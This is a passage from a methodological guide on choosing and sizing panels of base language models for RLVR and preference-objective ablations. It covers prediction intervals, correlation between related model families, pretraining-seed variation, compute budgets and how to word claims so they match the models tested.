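Prediction intervals are less dependable when the panel is small. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated intervals from between three and 100 studies. With few studies, most intervals covered nearly all of the true effects, but others covered far fewer. A 95% interval covers 95% of the true effects only on average over many repetitions, and a reader sees just one interval. They also note that the method's average coverage falls below 95% when there are few studies, and that the multiplier used to set the interval's width has no convincing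 theoretical basis. A team with five models should therefore publish the five separate effects as well as the interval.

Such a prediction can fail, as it did for SimPO. Its leads over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in Meng and colleagues' four comparisons vary less than expected from sampling error alone, so the estimated spread beyond that error is zero and the prediction interval runs from about 2 to 8 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues later got two Llama results with separate tuning, 0.8 and −0.9 points, and both fall outside the interval. The interval applied only to new models tuned with the original procedure.

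### When every model agrees

A team may find that a term helps every model in its panel. If a share $p$ of all model families would benefit, the chance that $M$ independently sampled families all benefit is $p^M$. The 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is

$$
p_{\min}=0.05^{1/M}
$$

| Families tested, all of which benefit | Lower bound on the share that would benefit |
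|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

A term that helps all three families tested could still fail on most families. A term that helps only 70% of families would still help all five families in a test 17% of the time, and all ten in a larger test about 3% of the time. The lower bound on the share of families that benefit is 74% if all ten tested families benefit, and 61% if nine do.

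These figures assume that the team can tell whether each model benefited. An effect of 1 point with a standard error of 2 is too uncertain to count as an agreement or an exception. Statistical tests can check whether all the effects in a set have the same direction, but Higgins and colleagues warn that these tests have little power in typical situations. A small panel may therefore contain a reversal even if the test finds none.

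### Models that share ancestors

The calculations so far treat each model as an independent draw, which real panels seldom provide. If the effects on two models from the same family have a correlation $\rho$, then $k$ models from that family are worth

$$
\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}
$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, four Llama models are worth about 1.2. The ten-model panel that Shao and colleagues used for random rewards contained four Qwen models, four Llama models and two OLMo models. At the same correlation, its plain average is about as precise as one from three independent models.

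The correlation may be much lower for some terms. Token-level averaging had opposite effects on two versions of Qwen3-8B (see Ablating the positive, negative and normalisation terms), so a second version from the same family can still provide new information. But a team can't know this before testing both, so it should assume that related models will add little information when it plans a panel.

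Counting model names is especially misleading when models descend from one another. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 21 reasoning models with different names and developers. All 21 descend from Qwen2.5, so testing an idea on all of them would test it on only one family. Eight started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek distilled.

Models from different families can also be related through traces from a shared teacher. DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, which improved when trained with random rewards, had the same teacher as its distilled Qwen models. For some terms, it may belong with them more than with the ordinary Llama models. A team should therefore list each model's family and any disclosed teachers that generated its training data.

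Developers also take much of their pretraining text from the same public web. This matters little for claims about present-day models only, since nearly all of them share that background. A claim that extends to models with very different training data is harder to support, because adding web-trained models to the panel can't show what would happen without web text.

Even within one model family, results can depend on chance differences in pretraining. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained 25 copies of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, with the same data and settings, varying only the initial weights and the order of the examples. They measured gender bias as the correlation between each copy's handling of pronouns for 60 occupations and official employment statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher with a single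 copy could have concluded that the training procedure produces hardly any bias or a great deal.

The team also tested a remedy by training every copy further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped, which lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. Each treated copy was paired with an untreated copy that had the same pretraining, as when the effect of a term is measured on one base model. This pairing revealed a consistent reduction even though the two sets of scores overlapped.

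The analysis has to allow for variation in both models and questions, as a comparison by Sellam and colleagues shows. They pretrained 25 new copies on swapped text from the start, and these had an average correlation 0.064 lower than the copies with the shorter treatment. They tested the difference by resampling, which means drawing new sets at random from the data and checking how often the result reverses. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the copies, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The evidence for a difference was therefore much weaker than resampling only the copies suggested.

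A team can use this method on a panel of base models by resampling the models and the benchmark questions together, keeping each model's two versions paired. It works poorly on a very small panel, because resampling three models can produce only ten different sets of models.

The 25 BERT pretraining runs share their data and design, so they can't represent different model families. They do show that a failure on a model such as OLMo 2 may come from one set of weights rather than from the training recipe. Developers usually release only one pretraining run, so outsiders can't tell which.

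### Choosing models at random or for contrast

No complete list of base models exists, and researchers don't choose their panels at random. The random-effects model doesn't strictly require random sampling. Higgins and colleagues replace it with a judgement they call exchangeability, which means that the effects may differ but nothing known in advance indicates which will be larger. If researchers know of a property that influences the effects, they can treat the effects as exchangeable only after accounting for it.

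Anyone who has read the earlier results expects random rewards to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than OLMo 2, so nobody could now treat the two models as interchangeable. An average gain across Qwen and OLMo models would mostly reflect how many Qwen models the team had included.

A team that wants an average across base models should first define which models it means, such as openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that gain from correct rewards. It can then list the families that qualify and choose one model from each, at random if it can't train them all. It should fix the list before training and report every model on it, since dropping the failures afterwards would make any term's effect look general.

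Choosing models that differ on a suspected moderator, such as pass@k before training, helps test whether the effect depends on that moderator. Suppose the available models' pass@k values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the effect rises or falls in a straight line with pass@k. Taking half the models from each end of the range then estimates the slope with one third of the variance of a random sample of the same size. Six models chosen this way would provide as much information about the slope as 18 random ones.

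The average effect over a panel of extreme models describes neither typical models nor all models, and the spread of effects exaggerates how much ordinary models differ. The panel also misses anything that happens only in models between the extremes. For example, the effect of random rewards on OLMo 2 rose and fell repeatedly between mid-training checkpoints (see Testing for prior skills and mid-training on reasoning traces), which testing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown.

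Models chosen because they differ in one way may also differ in others. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo-2-7B, for example, differ in maths training, but also in general data, prompt format and developer. Two OctoThinker branches make a much better contrast because they are more closely matched. One sensible compromise is to use unrelated families to estimate how much the effect varies, and a closely matched pair to test one explanation for the variation.

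### The case for studying one model closely

Requiring many models has drawbacks. Pretraining each copy of BERT took about 1,728 hours of TPU time, and BERT is far smaller than the models in most current ablations. Fine-tuning takes less compute, but a rule that every paper must cover ten families would exclude many university groups. It could also lead teams to replace one careful experiment with ten careless ones that use a single seed and borrowed settings on every model.

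*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a reply to Yarkoni, argues that generalisation comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, and that seeing an effect in many settings doesn't supply such a theory. It adds that past observations are an especially poor guide in psychology, because people behave differently as their knowledge changes.

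Developers keep changing the data they train base models on, so an average over Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, all from 2024, may not describe later models. An explanation of the result can still apply to them if it identifies a property that researchers can measure on a new model. For example, if penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones works only when the model already gives right answers a fair share of its probability, a pass@k test before training would show whether to try it.

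But explanations based on one model can be wrong. Studying one model closely doesn't guarantee an explanation that researchers can rely on for other models, as the unresolved dispute about clipping shows (see Ablating the clipping term under random rewards).

A single-model study is most valuable when it ends with a prediction about other models. The next experiment should then use a model on which rival explanations predict different results. Researchers may learn more from two models chosen this way than from ten chosen for variety. If nobody has an explanation to test, the same computing time is better used on a varied set of models.

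A team could also reduce the cost by pretraining dozens of small models, with 100 million or so parameters each, on different data. That would approach the 29 models needed for a 90% bound. The result would apply to small models trained on those kinds of data, so the team would still need to check it on a few larger ones.

### Panels for three budgets

The panels below are for an RLVR ablation. The GPU-hour figures assume 192 GPU-hours per run, the amount one run used in the ten-model random-reward study. Tuning means trying three learning rates, with one seed each, for each version of the objective on every model.

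| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 2 from different families | 5 from different families | 8 from different families and one matched pair |
| Seeds for each version | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Main runs | 8 | 20 | 60 |
| Random-reward runs | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Tuning runs | 12 | 30 | 60 |
| Total GPU-hours | 4,600 | 11,500 | 30,700 |
| Standard error of the average ($t=10$, $s=3$) | 7.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
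| Claim it can support | The effect on two named models, or a counterexample | A rough average and a first estimate of the spread | An average, a usable prediction interval and a test of one moderator |

The standard error for the large panel uses only the eight families, because the matched pair is there to test a moderator.

In a small panel of two models, one should be the model on which the effect first appeared. The other should have open training data, such as Olmo 3 7B, so that the team can search the data for benchmark questions and see which tasks mid-training covered. If the term clearly helps one model and harms the other, the team already knows that it doesn't help every model, and further money is better spent on finding out why the results differ.

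Candidates for the other three places in a medium panel include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The team should first train each model briefly with correct rewards. If a model doesn't improve, the team should replace it with one from another family and mention the replacement in the paper. The panel can mix pretrained-only and instruction-tuned models if the team only wants an average.

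In a large panel, the two extra models could be a matched pair, either OctoThinker branches or two copies of one model that the team has fine-tuned to have different habits. The team may learn from the pair why the effect varies. Adding a ninth and tenth family instead would cost the same and reduce the standard error only from 3.6 to 3.2 points.

In the small and medium panels, the random-reward runs use the full objective with two seeds per model, to measure how much of the total gain depends on correct rewards. The large panel includes random-reward runs of the objective both with and without the term, again with two seeds. If the term adds as many points under random rewards as under correct ones, it isn't helping the model learn from right answers. For a preference objective, the equivalent test is to randomly assign the preferred and rejected labels.

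Every panel also needs a benchmark whose questions are not in any of its models' training data. Questions written after one model's release may be in a newer model's training data, so recent questions need to postdate the newest model. Several hundred older questions with new numbers give more precise results than a recent 30-question exam, although a model may still have memorized the method. Problems can also be generated in any quantity, but they need to resemble the task the claim is about.

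A team can start with the two base models that seem most likely to give different results, and add others only if the two results agree. It should write down this rule beforehand, because stopping as soon as the average looks good would bias the result.

### Wording a claim to fit its panel

In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) report their panel openly but leave it out of the abstract. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two kinds of puzzle: finding the largest set of non-overlapping activities in a timetable, and finding the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers. The model has to give both the solution and its length, so a program can detect when the length is right but the solution is wrong.

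With a reward for the length alone, the model's most common solution in 256 attempts was right for about 34% of timetable puzzles, up from 0.4% before training. Rewarding the exact solution raised this to 72%. On the number lists, the length-only reward improved the lengths, but the solutions remained poor.

The abstract reports that RLVR improves scores "but often by reinforcing superficial heuristics", and doesn't name a base model. The limitations section identifies the model as Qwen and notes that the conclusions may not hold for other model families. An appendix reports similar trends on both puzzles when the length-only experiment is repeated on Llama-3.1-8B. For the other reward designs, the paper reports results only on Qwen.

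| Claim | Base models tested | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Training can improve answers without improving the reasoning behind them | Qwen, with a similar trend on Llama | "RLVR can improve answers without improving the solutions behind them" |
| A length-only reward improves final answers | Qwen and Llama | "On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, a length-only reward improved final answers on both puzzles" |
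| Rewarding the exact solution works better than rewarding its length | Qwen | "On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewarding the exact solution gave more correct solutions" |

A single model is enough to support the first claim because it is worded with "can", as is Alam and Rastogi's own summary of these results. The second and third claims need to include the names of the models. Adding the names would lengthen the abstract by about ten words, and a reader who uses Llama would then know which finding to try.

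If a study uses a larger panel of models, its abstract should give the number of model families, the average effect and the range. A hypothetical abstract might say, "Across five model families, the term added 4 points on average, with effects from −2 to +11." This is more useful than "the term improves reasoning across diverse models" because it shows that the term did not clearly help every family. If the team chose its models for contrast, it should report the effect for each group and leave out the overall average.

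Failures need to be reported as precisely as successes. Readers can work out what to try next from "The term had no measurable effect on OLMo-2-7B with the settings tuned on Qwen", whereas "The term doesn't work on OLMo" also covers models and settings that nobody has tested.
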